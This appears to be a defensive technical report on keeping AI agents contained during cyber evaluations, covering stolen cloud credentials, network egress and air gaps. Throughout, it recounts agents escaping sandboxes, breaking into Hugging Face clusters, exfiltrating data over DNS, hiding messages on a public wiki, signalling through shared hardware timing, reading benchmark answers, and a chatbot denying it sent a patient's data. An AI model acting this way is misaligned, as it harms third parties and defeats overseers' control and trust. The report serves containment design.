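For most tests, a flaw in the provider's shared services is probably the least likely of the four ways out. In the known incidents, agents found leaked keys, open networks and a badly isolated mirror, all of which were easier to exploit. A large provider has security staff, pays outsiders to look for flaws and can repair a service for all its customers at once, while an evaluator's own mistake may stay in place until an agent finds it.

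The lack of incidents is less reassuring because agents have already attacked Hugging Face in a very similar way. Hugging Face is also a shared service, where common servers process the datasets that customers upload, and the agents broke into those servers by uploading datasets. OpenAI adds that one of these datasets made a server return some of the data stored next to it in memory. In CosmosEscape, too, input that any customer can send gave access to a privileged program that handles every customer's input. However, Hugging Face was not the cloud the agents were running on.

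AI is also making these flaws easier to find. Wiz had help on CosmosEscape from an early version of Atlas, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities. People led that work, so it doesn't show that an agent could have done it alone during a test. But an agent looking for benchmark answers would have a good reason to try, because a flaw like CosmosEscape would let it look up a chosen organisation and open that organisation's databases. That would be far more useful to it than a few bytes per second from an unknown neighbour.

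The possible harm is also much greater than with the other ways out, since one flaw can expose every customer of a service. An evaluator can't fix the service, but it can often keep the agent away from it. In the example with forty containers per machine, each virtual machine loads its tasks from the provider's storage service. The controller outside the sandbox could load the files instead and pass them in. The sandbox would then need neither a connection to the storage service nor an identity that the service accepts.

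## What can an agent do with the credentials it finds?

OpenAI's agents needed software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems, but once inside they spread mostly by using credentials stored there. How far an agent can get with a stolen credential depends on what the identity behind it is allowed to do and which other credentials that identity can access.

### How programs get an identity

On AWS, a machine or program usually works under a role, a named set of permissions with no password. A rented virtual machine collects temporary keys for its role from the instance metadata service, which AWS makes available inside each machine. The keys expire after some hours, and the machine fetches new ones. The service answers any program on the machine that can reach it. Unless the operator blocks access to the service, an agent in a container may be able to collect the virtual machine's keys without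 escaping the container.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has its own identities. It groups containers into pods and runs each pod under a service account. By default, it puts a signed token identifying that account inside the pod. The machines in the cluster, called nodes, also have identities.

Databases, code-hosting sites and commercial tools are often outside both systems and need their own passwords or keys. Operators keep these credentials in a secret store, and many remain valid until someone manually replaces them.

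Nearly all of these credentials work for anyone who holds a copy. When someone uses a stolen copy, the logs record the activity as the rightful owner's, which makes the theft hard to notice.

### How the rules combine

AWS refuses any request that no rule allows. An administrator attaches allow rules to a role and can also give it a permission boundary, which grants nothing but caps what the allow rules can grant. The organisation that owns the account can set another cap on every identity in it. An explicit denial in any of these places overrides every allow rule. In the ordinary case, an identity's real permissions are

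(A ∩ B ∩ O) − D

where A is everything the allow rules permit, B is the permission boundary, O is the organisation's cap and D is everything that any rule denies.

Suppose a sandbox role has allow rules for reading tasks, saving results, changing the firewall and creating new identities. The boundary covers only the first three, and the organisation denies firewall changes, so the role can only read tasks and save results. If someone later adds a careless allow rule, the role gains no further access as long as the boundary and the denial stay in place.

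The formula leaves out rules attached to a resource instead of an identity. Such a rule can be enough to grant access within one account, but both accounts have to allow a request that crosses between them.

Excessive permissions are harder to contain in Kubernetes. Its standard role system has only allow rules, so no rule can cancel what another grants. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip the permission check entirely.

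### Counting what one sandbox can reach

A graph of identities and resources shows blast radius better than a list of permissions, because an agent can often use one identity to reach another. Arrows run from each identity to everything it can read or change, from each resource to every credential stored in it, and from anything an agent can change to every machine that runs its contents. The blast radius of a compromised component is everything an agent can reach from it by following the arrows.

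Security Magazine describes an attack that took less than an hour. The attackers took cloud keys from a compromised workload and used them to find another key in a secret store. That key let them into an intermediate server, from which they could reach a database and copy its contents. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes another breach in which each platform may have had controls, but the attackers got through using the links between platforms.

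A hypothetical evaluator has 200 sandboxes and a private package registry. Every sandbox regularly installs the same package from the registry, and so does a build server whose role can change the evaluator's cloud account. All the sandboxes share one registry credential, which allows both reading and writing.

An agent that misuses this credential can replace the shared package. The other 199 sandboxes and the build server then run the agent's code the next time they install the package, and the build server gives the agent access to the cloud account. If each sandbox instead has its own read-only credential that expires when the run ends, the agent can read the registry but can't take over anything outside its own sandbox.

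The second design changes two things at once, so the table separates them.

| Registry credentials | Other sandboxes one agent can take over | Build server and cloud account | Runs interrupted by cancelling a stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, read and write | 199 | Within reach | 200 |
| 200 separate, read and write | 199 | Within reach | 1 |
| One shared, read-only | 0 | Out of reach | 200 |
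| 200 separate, read-only, short-lived | 0 | Out of reach | 1 |

Removing write access accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the damage an agent could do with a credential. Giving each run its own credential doesn't reduce that damage by itself, but it lets the evaluator see which run did what and stop one run without stopping the rest. Responders have a reason to hesitate before canceling a shared credential, because doing so would stop every run that uses it.

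Write access also makes rare misbehaviour much more damaging. If each of 200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tampering with the package, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Tampering by one agent compromises all 200 sandboxes, so the average is about 36 compromised sandboxes per test. With read-only credentials the average is 0.2, because each misbehaving agent compromises only its own sandbox.

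These counts assume that the registry enforces its own rules, but OpenAI's package mirror often didn't. A flaw in the registry can let one workload affect another in ways that no permission list shows. OpenAI reports that from 9 July, one agent exploited a flaw in the mirror to store its own container image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. The agent did this so that its assigned target would run the image, which would have solved its task. Any other workload that fetched the trusted image through the mirror could have received the agent's version instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

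### What stopped the agents at Hugging Face, and what didn't

The attack on Hugging Face is a natural comparison because agents with similar footholds got very different results. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took over a production worker and obtained the temporary credentials of the node the worker ran on, which let it read details of that node and its pod. It then requested wider listings and the cluster's stored secrets, but the cluster denied both requests.

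That refusal was correct, but the node's credentials still gave indirect access to the rest of the cluster. According to noze, the attacker also used node credentials to request fresh tokens for service accounts. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* identifies the accounts as those of the storage driver, the software that connects disks to pods. Their tokens lasted 24 hours, and their role allowed them to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used that role to start a pod with access to its host's files, gained root on the node and spread to eleven nodes.

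The agents could now read the cluster's secrets, and a single stored object held 136 keys. Everywan writes that a stolen credential's blast radius "is decided by the ones sitting next to it." One of those keys was the credential for an internal connector, part of Hugging Face's tool for managing access to its clusters.

Several clusters used the same connector credential. Through a provisioning error, Hugging Face had placed the credential's account in system:masters, the group that skips permission checks. An agent used the credential late on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command ran on a Hugging Face worker. Within a second, it had full administrator rights on two clusters, according to Hugging Face as relayed by trackr.live.

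OpenAI reports that the tool listed about 54 clusters as possible destinations, but neither company says that the agents took over all of them. OpenAI describes the first use of the credential as read-only, with rights equivalent to an administrator's. Within hours, agents had created pods in two connected clusters, so they could also make changes. Keeping the clusters separate gave Hugging Face little protection once one credential opened several of them.

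Tailscale (2026), which makes the software behind Hugging Face's private network, says the agents used a reusable key from the same store to add 181 machines to that network over several days, each with the access of an automated test machine. noze also gives the figure 181, but as the number of enrolled devices the agents could reach. The agents found another key in the store that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. An intruder with a signing key can make new tokens at will, so cancelling the old ones does not keep the intruder out until the owner replaces the key.

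The credentials the agents took also included dozens of keys to outside services, according to OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI's report doesn't describe the agents using these keys, but each was a possible route from Hugging Face to one of its suppliers.

The defenders' clearest success was keeping the agents out of the main production database. OpenAI lists production database credentials among those the agents took, but SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that the agents never got into the main database because it accepted connections only over private links and from approved addresses. OpenAI's first announcement said the agents did get in, but Hugging Face's later reconstruction corrected this. A credential is useful only where its holder can connect, so a graph of permissions alone overstates what an agent can reach.

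noze concludes that the attack depended on identities more than on code, and that the connector mistake was worth more than all the zero-days. That is true of the spread inside Hugging Face. The agents still needed a flaw in the dataset software to get their first foothold, and with tighter permissions that flaw would probably have cost Hugging Face a few workers instead of several clusters.

OpenAI's own systems had similar weaknesses. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Agents then collected cloud credentials from a compromised machine and read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They also used an identity inside the test environment to change the boundary around it by creating public load balancers,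 which direct internet traffic to internal machines. This may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

### When containers on one machine share their roles

Giving each container its own narrow role may not stop one container from using another's role. *ECScape* (Haziz, 2025) demonstrated this on Amazon's Elastic Container Service (ECS), which runs customers' containers, in the version where a customer's containers share a rented virtual machine.

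A management program on each machine receives temporary credentials for every container there and hands them out. Haziz found that a container could read the machine's own credentials from the metadata service, use them to impersonate the management program and receive every container's credentials. This broke the separation between the roles of containers on the same machine, and it required neither root on the host nor a kernel flaw.

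In the demonstration, the attacking container had a role that denied every action on AWS. It took the role of a neighbouring container and deleted a storage folder, then took credentials meant for starting another neighbour and read a database secret. The denial didn't prevent this because it applied only to the attacker's own role.

AWS replied that the service was working as designed, because containers that share a virtual machine belong to the same trust domain unless the customer separates them. It issued no patch but changed its documentation to warn that one task might be able to obtain another's credentials. Containers are indeed a weak boundary. But the attack worked with the default settings, and a customer who gives each container its own role could easily believe that the roles are isolated. ECS customers can avoid the problem by using AWS's Fargate service, which runs each task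 in its own microVM.

Because of ECScape, an evaluator has to add up permissions for each virtual machine. If forty sandboxes share a machine, it is safest to assume that any one of them can use the roles of all forty, plus the machine's own role. A sandbox for a harmless coding test shouldn't share a machine with a process that can publish software or manage accounts.

### No standing roles in the sandbox

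Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is the safest option. If a controller outside the sandbox fetches the tasks and collects the results, the agent's machine needs no cloud role. The controller can also hold the language model's API key. An agent that gains root on its machine then finds no cloud identity to steal and has to look for another way out.

The evaluator has to remove the virtual machine's role as well as the container's. In many setups the machine needs a role to start containers or write logs, and operators rarely consider that the agent can use it too. Logging can often go through the controller instead. If the machine still needs a role, the evaluator should assume that an agent will eventually gain access to it.

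Some tasks require a credential. For these, Tailscale recommends a proxy that adds the credential to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the service but can't copy the key, pass it to others or use it after the run. The agent can still misuse the key during the run, because the proxy will also add it to harmful requests unless someone has limited what the proxy forwards. The proxy is also a shared component with outside access, much like the mirror that OpenAI's agents broke into. Tailscale, which sells such a proxy, says the proxy would have prevented the theft of the 136 keys if Hugging Face had fully deployed it. That is plausible for stored keys, though no one has tested the proxy against these agents.

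Tailscale also argues for replacing stored keys with short-lived ones that the cloud issues to a particular running workload. Its customers already had this option for the network key, but the company admits too few use it. If the operator configures such a key carefully, it is of little use on another machine. But an agent that controls that workload can still request a new key, as agents did with node credentials at Hugging Face.

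The lifetime of a short-lived credential also has to be short compared with an attack. The storage driver's tokens lasted 24 hours, while the agents needed less than 13 hours to go from one worker to several clusters. The attack reported in Security Magazine took under an hour. Expiry is therefore weak protection against an agent already at work, although it is good protection against someone who finds a key months later.

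### Blocking the metadata service

Haziz calls blocking the metadata service the most effective single defence against ECScape. Blocking it would also have hindered the agents at Hugging Face, where compromised pods got node credentials from the service. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the service after the incident.

The block is easy to add, and few test tasks need the service. An operator usually can't switch the service off for the entire machine, because the management program may depend on it, so the block has to apply to the containers. It then fails if an agent escapes its container and controls the host, as two agents at OpenAI did on 9 July. The block is therefore useful alongside an empty machine role, but it is a poor replacement for one.

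### Denials that the workload can't lift

A denial rule set in the evaluator's central account applies even to administrators of the test account, who cannot edit it. Evaluators can use such rules to block the few actions that should never happen during a test, such as opening the network to the internet, creating long-lived keys, or switching off logs. A rule against opening the network to the internet would have stopped OpenAI's agents from creating public load balancers on 19 July, if it had covered the identities they stole. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers and says it is adding controls that prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

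AWS's organisation-wide denials don't bind the management account, so an evaluator should use that account only for managing the organisation. The denials also apply only to requests to the cloud's control plane, not to ordinary network traffic, so an agent with an open internet connection can attack a stranger's website without needing any AWS permission.

Kubernetes roles can grant permissions but not deny them, so operators have to use admission controls instead. These check each request to create or change something, after the permission check, and can reject a pod that asks for access to its host. Hugging Face says it introduced stricter admission controls alongside its first disclosure. The controls also apply to members of the system:masters group, but those administrators can normally remove them, so operators have to keep the group nearly empty.

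### A separate account for each evaluation

Because access between accounts needs permission from both sides, a new account starts with almost no connection to the evaluator's other systems. An agent that becomes its administrator can ruin the test and run up a bill, but can't read the company's source code or payroll. The evaluator can also delete the whole account afterwards, which removes hidden administrator accounts and keys that responders might otherwise miss, such as the signing key that agents obtained at OpenAI on 19 July.

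Separate accounts protect less when they share services. In the example with 200 sandboxes, moving the build server to another account would not help if it kept installing packages from the registry that the agents can write to. A malicious package could still run on the build server and use the server's own legitimate role. The evaluator should copy the necessary packages into the test account beforehand and prevent anything outside that account from installing packages from it. Hugging Face's connector created a similar risk because one credential joined clusters that were otherwise separate.

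Separate accounts take more work because each needs its own network, limits and logging. An evaluator can automate most of this, and one account per evaluation is far easier to manage than one per run. An agent could still cross the account boundary through a flaw in the provider's own identity system, but mistakes like the one with the connector are much more common.

Removing roles from the sandbox and its host comes first among the four measures because it makes the others matter less. A separate account should come next because it limits the damage from any role the evaluator forgot to remove, while the metadata block and the central denials cover narrower failures.

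### Keys that belong to strangers

None of these measures would have stopped the agents from using the 14 Hugging Face tokens they found on 10 July. Hugging Face's rules determined what those tokens could do, and a denial in OpenAI's cloud account did not affect them.

Agents have found other credentials besides the 14 tokens. On 13 May, an agent in a training run had already used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for its missing protein file. The credential for the Organization 1 account came from an archive of a public paste site, where people share text. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left behind. An agent with internet access can find many such credentials, and the evaluator can't list them in advance.

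Account owners and services are better placed to help. Owners can use tokens that expire and permit only what a program needs. A service can search public uploads for its own tokens and cancel them, and the 14 tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. But these measures would require third parties to protect themselves from somebody else's test.

The evaluator can search its records after a test and warn the owners of any credentials that its agents found. A text search can miss most of them. OpenAI's agents had encoded much of what they stole from Hugging Face, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. By then an agent may have used a key for days, so the evaluator's main protection against leaked credentials is to keep the agent from connecting to the services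 that accept them.

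## Which network controls keep an agent inside?

An evaluator can control egress, the network traffic leaving the test environment, to keep an agent away from strangers' websites and from services that accept leaked keys. Good egress controls keep working after an agent takes over its own machine. But the agents that got out of closed environments in 2026 mostly did so through a service they were allowed to use, so the evaluator also has to know what each permitted service can reach.

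### From logging to no route

The table lists the main controls from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What it inspects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open access with logging | The destination, time and size of each connection | Encrypted content; it also blocks nothing |
| Blocklist | Whether a destination is on a list of forbidden ones | Any harmful destination that nobody has listed |
| Allowlist of names | Whether the requested site is on a list of permitted ones | What the agent does on a permitted site |
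| Filtering proxy | Whole requests, including uploads, if it can decrypt them | Messages hidden in permitted requests, and traffic that takes another path |
| Read-only cache | Whether it holds a stored copy of the requested page | Attacks on the cache software itself |
| No route | Nothing, because the sandbox's own network has no way out | Paths through other machines on that network |

AISI's cyber ranges had open internet access with logging in July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July. The alert also depended on the agent using a conspicuous tool, since ordinary encrypted traffic to GitHub would probably not have stood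 out when agents were supposed to download tools. Logs help an evaluator work out whom to warn afterwards, but they do little to protect people during an attack.

A blocklist protects only the destinations someone thought to include. PyPI blocked certain email providers to deter disposable accounts, but Mythos 5 found a provider that wasn't on the list. An evaluator can usefully block a few specific destinations, such as its own company network, but can't list every third party on the internet.

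An allowlist blocks every site that isn't listed, so forgetting a site breaks a task instead of exposing a third party. But a firewall filters by network address, and thousands of websites may share one address. To tell them apart, the filter usually relies on the site name that the agent's own program gives when it connects, which may be false. Encryption hides everything sent after that. An agent can also find material it shouldn't use on a permitted site. Kimi K3 read its benchmark's answers on GitHub, which was on the allowlist, without having to give a false name.

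A filtering proxy sits between the sandbox and the internet and reads each request, so it can permit downloads but refuse uploads, or permit one project on a code-hosting site and no others. To read encrypted traffic, it presents its own certificate in place of the website's, which the agent may notice. Fortune (2026) reports that the model that published the PyPI package took its surroundings for a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the certificates. A decrypting proxy also makes connections to real websites show certificates from an unfamiliar authority, so an evaluator who uses one should tell the agent that the proxy is there and that the websites are real.

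A read-only cache answers from stored copies and sends nothing out. Many caches fetch a page live when they have no copy, which makes them proxies. The requested address then leaves the environment and can carry a message. In an OpenAI example based on behaviour it saw in training, an agent writes test answers and questions for other agents into a web address on a shared page. OpenAI's own web cache was apparently not read-only, because in May the agents that got online through it sent write requests to Hugging Face and created a repository there.

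If the sandbox has no route to outside networks, the agent can contact only the components that the evaluator put there. It can get out only if one of those components has its own outside connection. An air gap goes further and removes every path out of the whole system.

### Following the arrows

A firewall rule covers one connection, but an agent can use a chain of them. The simplest chain has three parts:

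```
sandbox → package mirror → internet
```

This is transitive egress. The rules permit each arrow, and together the arrows lead to a place that no rule lets the sandbox contact.

To find such paths, an evaluator can draw an arrow from each component to every other component that will accept and act on something it sends. The search starts with a set containing only the sandbox, R₀ = {sandbox}, and repeats one step:

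Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {everything that a member of Rₖ has an arrow to}

It stops when the set no longer grows. If the set includes the internet, there is a possible way out.

Suppose a sandbox may contact a package mirror, a name-lookup server, a shared storage folder and a metrics service that records how busy the machines are. Three of these connect to the internet themselves. The mirror connects to public registries, the lookup server to other lookup servers, and the metrics service to its supplier's website. The storage folder provides a fourth path through another machine, which reads the results and has internet access. A review of the sandbox's own firewall rules would have found none of these paths.

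Some paths are easier to use than others. A lookup server forwards questions by design, but a mirror should fetch only packages, so the agent usually needs to find a flaw in it. The storage path works only if the agent can plant a file that makes the machine reading it do something unintended. An evaluator should still list every path, because the agent's task is to find such flaws.

| Component | How it can lead outside | Case in 2026 | How to close the path |
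|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Contacts public registries | Artifactory at OpenAI | Load packages beforehand and remove the mirror's internet access |
| Name lookup (DNS) | Passes unknown names to outside servers | An OpenAI training run in September | Answer from a fixed list and forward nothing |
| Target machine | Has its own connection | Two of the incidents at Irregular | Apply the agent's network rules to its targets |
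| Private link | Joins the sandbox to another network, with that network's exits | OpenAI's links between its sandboxes and its web cache, which it deleted in July | Remove the link or include the other network in the search |
| Shared storage | Holds files that a connected machine later opens | Datasets uploaded to Hugging Face | Open the files only on a machine that is also offline |
| Metrics or logging service | Can contact outside addresses | OpenAI's containment tests, published in October | Let the service receive data but start no connections |
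| Control plane | Can create a route that did not exist before | Public load balancers at OpenAI | Keep cloud identities out of the sandbox and forbid new routes from a central account |

Configuration files are a good start for the list, but they leave out what the cloud adds automatically. Rented networks usually come with a built-in DNS server and a metadata service. On AWS, ordinary firewall rules don't apply to queries sent to the built-in DNS server, so the customer has to filter them separately. Records of actual traffic help find such connections.

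The evaluator should then repeat the search from the host, because an agent that escapes its container inherits the host's connections, including those for management and software updates. The control plane needs a different check because an identity with the right permissions can use it to add a connection after the evaluator has finished the graph, even if the control plane itself has no internet connection that an agent can use.

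The metrics service in the table comes from OpenAI's test of its own rebuilt defences, described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. OpenAI gave agents full control of a host in a copy of its research environment to see whether the outer network would contain them by itself. One agent used a connection that the firewall permitted to reach a metrics-service login interface that should have been blocked, then got the interface to fetch outside addresses. By then, OpenAI had spent three months closing such paths.

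Some connections between machines don't appear in any network configuration. Constantin reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) that, in the same exercise, agents on separate machines signalled to each other through the timing of shared hardware. An offline sandbox that shares hardware with an online one may therefore have a very slow path to the internet, if the two agents cooperate.

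Cutting any one arrow closes a path, and cutting the last one often disrupts the agents' work least. If the evaluator cuts the mirror off from the internet, the agents can still use every package already stored there, whereas cutting the sandbox off from the mirror would take away their packages.

### Offline except for DNS

DNS is the easiest path to forget because nearly every program uses it before connecting to anything else. A lookup server that has no record of a name queries other servers, ending with one run by the name's owner. An agent can therefore send that owner a short message in the name it looks up and receive a message in the answer.

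Until early 2026, ChatGPT's code sandbox, which runs programs for the product's users, blocked web requests but not DNS (Machine Herald, 2026). Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, demonstrated how an attacker could exploit this gap. According to Claw Times, a customised version of ChatGPT in the demonstration posed as a health analyst and sent out data from a patient's uploaded lab results. When the user asked whether it had sent the file anywhere, it said no. The researchers also used DNS to send commands into the sandbox and run them there.

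OpenAI patched the flaw, but it isn't publicly known whether any customised chatbots exploited it before then. The published accounts are short and second-hand, but they agree on the weakness. The model's assurance was useless as a test of the boundary, because a model's account of its environment can draw only on what it has been told or has tried.

Less than six months later, one of OpenAI's own training environments failed in a similar way. On 20 September, a research agent was assigned to search for information about people. Its traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the DNS filtering and queried a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." Monitoring raised an alarm, but according to OpenAI's incident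 record, the training job kept running for about two and a half hours after staff began looking. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training until 1 October.

In a third example from 2026, the network filter in Vercel Sandbox let data out to networks the customer had not approved. None of the three cases required escaping from a container or virtual machine.

Blocking DNS completely can break legitimate software, as Machine Herald notes, which may be why a general-purpose product left it open. DNS is easier to restrict in a cyber evaluation, because the evaluator knows the names of the machines in the exercise and can run a lookup server that resolves only those names and forwards no queries to other servers.

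### Why one permitted website can be enough

If a permitted website accepts uploads, an agent can use it to send out data, leave messages or deceive people. A site that runs users' code is even riskier, because the agent's program can run on the site's machines and use their internet connection. The firewall doesn't block either use, because the agent is connecting only to a permitted site.

The uploads can be ordinary. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that in June, OpenAI's agents used a public German wiki to store messages, including some about getting past sandbox restrictions. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent noticed the order and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would stay up longer. The agents had not hacked the wiki, but its administrator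 had to clean up the pages left by OpenAI's experiment.

Sites that run code are hard to recognise. Hugging Face hosts small applications for its users, and in May agents turned one into a relay for their traffic. During the July attack, an agent used a public screenshot service in much the same way. The service opened a page the agent had written, code in the page fetched data from other sites, and the agent read the data from the resulting screenshot. Few people compiling an allowlist would realise that a screenshot service runs code written by strangers.

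Tunnelling services also get around firewall rules against incoming connections, because they pass incoming traffic through a connection that the sandbox itself opened. OpenAI reports that in AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used such a service to make the server with attack code reachable from the public internet.

An evaluator can leave out wikis and tunnels without losing much realism, but GitHub and the package registries are harder to leave out because attackers get many of their tools there. Yet GitHub also lets users create accounts, write to strangers and run programs. A proxy that refuses uploads removes most of the danger, but not all, because some sites change their contents in response to an ordinary page request. Copying the necessary tools into the sandbox before the test is safer.

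### The rules after the incidents

OpenAI changed the most. In its August plan, it requires two separate layers of network control around high-risk or untrusted code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It also bars workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new ways out. High-risk code gets no internet access, either directly or through other systems. It may use only a cached service, and only where a task needs it. Other research workloads can apply for live fetching case by case.

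A second layer helps only where it can fail separately from the first. If each layer had a 1% chance of containing a gap, and the gaps were unrelated, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 10,000. But traffic to a service that both layers permit passes through both, as traffic to OpenAI's mirror did on 9 July. For this reason, OpenAI says it is also isolating, restricting or replacing every service its sandboxes can still reach.

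OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a better standard, which is that compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. An evaluator can check this on the graph by assuming that the agent controls each component in turn and following the arrows that remain. A package mirror fails if it has its own internet connection. It passes if a separate machine downloads the packages and copies them into the mirror, and the mirror can't contact that machine or anything else outside.

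OpenAI announced that standard in August, a month before the DNS incident. Either OpenAI had not yet fully applied the controls to the training environment, or both layers let the lookups through. The standard also delayed research, with a significant number of workloads still on hold in August until OpenAI could move them to the new setup.

Anthropic blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and has retired some shared internal services. It did most of that work before the incidents at Irregular came to light in July. For cyber evaluations, including those its partners run on unreleased models, Anthropic now asks for a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API, the interface through which programs use the model, and the API keys should be kept outside the sandbox. On 9 October, Anthropic ended live internet access in all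 its internal evaluations, according to Constantin.

The API connection also belongs on the graph. Some model APIs offer web search or file storage, and an agent that could use them from inside the sandbox would have another transitive path. Running the controller outside the sandbox avoids this problem because the sandbox then doesn't need to contact the API.

Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. These findings support a simple default of blocking network access, so that the network stays closed if someone forgets a setting.

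AISI still allows live internet access from its cyber ranges, but staff now have to justify it, whereas it used to be the default. AISI is also adding fine-grained controls to the ranges. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's rule for exceptions is stricter. When an outside evaluator needs internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic and the evaluator have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic's condition protects third parties better, provided the evaluator applies it honestly, because a good reason for internet access doesn't make an agent safer once it is online.

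On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had built an "offline world". All reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, the stage in which they learn by trying tasks and receiving rewards, now uses stored web pages. The infrastructure around the sandboxes still has some outside connections for metrics, logs and identity checks. An agent could also get out through these connections, as the metrics service showed.

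### Substitutes for the live internet

Closing the network can make an agent more likely to look for a way out. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken, as with the unreachable files in May. An evaluator who closes the network therefore has to supply what the tasks need.

| Substitute | What the agent can still do | What the test loses |
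|---|---|---|
| Preloaded packages | Install common tools and libraries | Tools that the evaluator did not foresee, and recent versions |
| Recorded web content | Search and read stored pages | Current information, logins, and any response to what the agent writes |
| Simulated services | Create accounts, publish files and change data on imitation sites | The variety of the real internet and the reactions of real people |

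Preloaded packages are the cheapest option and suit tasks like those in ExploitGym, which already supply the vulnerable program. The main drawback is that a capable agent may need an unusual tool and score lower without it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording which packages agents request in early runs and adding the reasonable ones. They should add them between runs, because a mirror that fetches packages on demand reopens the network path that preloading closed.

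Recorded web content gives an agent far more to read. OpenAI stores and indexes large numbers of pages, which the models can search and browse. The content can be entirely real, but it stops at the recording date. This matters in hacking tests because attackers often use flaws that have only just become public, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. A model tested on recorded pages may look less dangerous than it would be with current security news.

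Unlike live access, recording also lets the evaluator leave out the benchmark's answers. A stored page might still contain a stranger's leaked key, but the agent could not reach the service that accepts it.

Simulated services give an agent the most freedom to act. WebArena, an independent research project described by 凤凰网, provides a shopping site, a forum, a content-management system, a platform for software projects, a map and a wiki. Evaluators can run all of them on their own machines. The sites work and hold realistic data, so WebArena can check results directly. If the task is to create a code repository, it checks whether the right repository now exists.

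An imitation of PyPI would have spared the 15 real systems in the Mythos 5 exercise. It is fairly easy to build because the registry mostly stores and serves files. GitHub is much harder to imitate because much depends on its users. A simulation needs people or other models to play the maintainers, and they may be more or less suspicious than the real maintainers in AISI's test.

A simulation can also distort a test of a model's behaviour, because an agent that recognises the simulation may do things that it would avoid on a real site. This is often acceptable when measuring hacking skill, since the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the attack works. A test of whether a model respects third parties' systems needs a more convincing simulation, but it doesn't need to involve real third parties.

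## Can a commercial cloud provide an air gap?

A true air gap has no network paths, so an evaluator would not have to close them one by one. But cloud companies and security vendors use the term for several arrangements, some of which only block a path that still exists.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and people move any data between them by hand. The definition doesn't mention radio. In a discussion of security rules for companies that issue website certificates, Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly".

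NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to treat its entries as "official" or "preferred", and vendors often define "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and rates the logical and cloud types as easier to keep up to date but less secure. TechTarget's *air gapping* even includes systems on the same network that are separated only by measures such as encryption and access rules. An evaluator therefore has to ask which connections an "air-gapped" system still has.

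### Four things called an air gap

| Arrangement | Connections that remain | Who shares the hardware | Does it meet NIST's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud network with no internet route | The control plane, the provider's built-in services and the physical network | Any of the provider's customers | No |
| Disconnected region run by a provider | Links to its customers' own networks, and a channel for updates | Customers the provider admits, mostly government agencies | Towards the internet, if people carry the updates across |
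| Disconnected hardware on the customer's premises | The customer's own network, if attached, and updates on portable media | Nobody outside the customer's organisation | Yes, if the customer attaches no other network |
| Isolated laboratory | People and the media they carry | Nobody outside the evaluator's organisation | Yes |

An evaluator can set up a private network in minutes, and it is a sensible start for most tests. But the evaluator creates it over the internet, through the provider's control plane, and anyone with the right identity can use that control plane to add an internet route. OpenAI's agents did something similar on 19 July when they created public load balancers.

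Since 2014, AWS has run a region (a group of data centres operated as a unit) for the US government's top-secret work. It is separate from the public internet and has its own control plane, so an agent that escaped its sandbox there could not reach websites on the public internet. But the agent would share the region with intelligence agencies, so a flaw in the hypervisor or a shared service might do more harm than in an ordinary region. Few evaluators could get access to the region anyway.

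Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on racks in the customer's building and never needs to contact Google or the internet. AWS's Outposts racks also sit in the customer's building, but they depend on a link to an AWS region, so they are not disconnected. The main drawback of on-site hardware is its fixed capacity. An evaluator who needs a thousand sandboxes for one afternoon has to pay for racks that stand idle for the rest of the month.

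In an isolated laboratory, the evaluator owns all the equipment and has to maintain it. IBM notes that physically separate systems take a lot of effort to update, so known flaws may stay unpatched longer. These flaws are less serious than on a shared cloud, because an agent that escapes its virtual machine can reach only the evaluator's other equipment. Researchers have sent data across physical gaps using sound, heat and stray radio signals, but these covert channels are usually slow and need a receiver nearby.

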